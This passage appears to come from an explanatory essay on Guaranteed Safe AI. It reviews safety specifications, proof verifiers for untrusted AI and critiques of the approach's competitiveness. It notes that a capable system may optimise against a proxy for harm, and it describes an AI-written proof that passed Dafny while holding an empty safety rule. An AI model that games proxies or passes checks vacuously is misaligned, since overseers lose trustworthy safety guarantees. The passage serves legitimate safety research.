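Writing the safety specification is a separate problem. For a self-driving car, designers can forbid collisions without defining exactly what a pedestrian looks like to the camera. For a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, they would need to define harm and predict what people will do with the advice. They could use a measurable stand-in for harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that it may stop matching real harm once a capable system optimises against it. Their suggestions include learning the specification from data and having AI systems criticise proposed specifications, but they acknowledge that human preferences can remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

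The verifier seems the most achievable of the three parts. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one, so an untrusted AI can search for it. In *Containment Verification*, language models have already written proofs for small agent frameworks, and Dafny accepted them. However, one of those proofs contained an empty safety rule, which better theorem proving wouldn't have fixed.

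Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a restricted, verified AI would be uncompetitive with a generally capable one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall, because developers could reuse specifications and verification methods for each new AI. But reuse wouldn't widen the range of tasks that anyone can specify. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover if it is limited to tasks that people can formally verify.

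There is more agreement about narrow uses. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. A commenter who considers most of the wider plan premature still thinks AI could help secure computer systems this way. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect partial successes, such as secure logins and hardware that works only in a permitted location. Engineers design much of these systems themselves, so they have a better chance of making them match their models than they would with a city street or a human mind.
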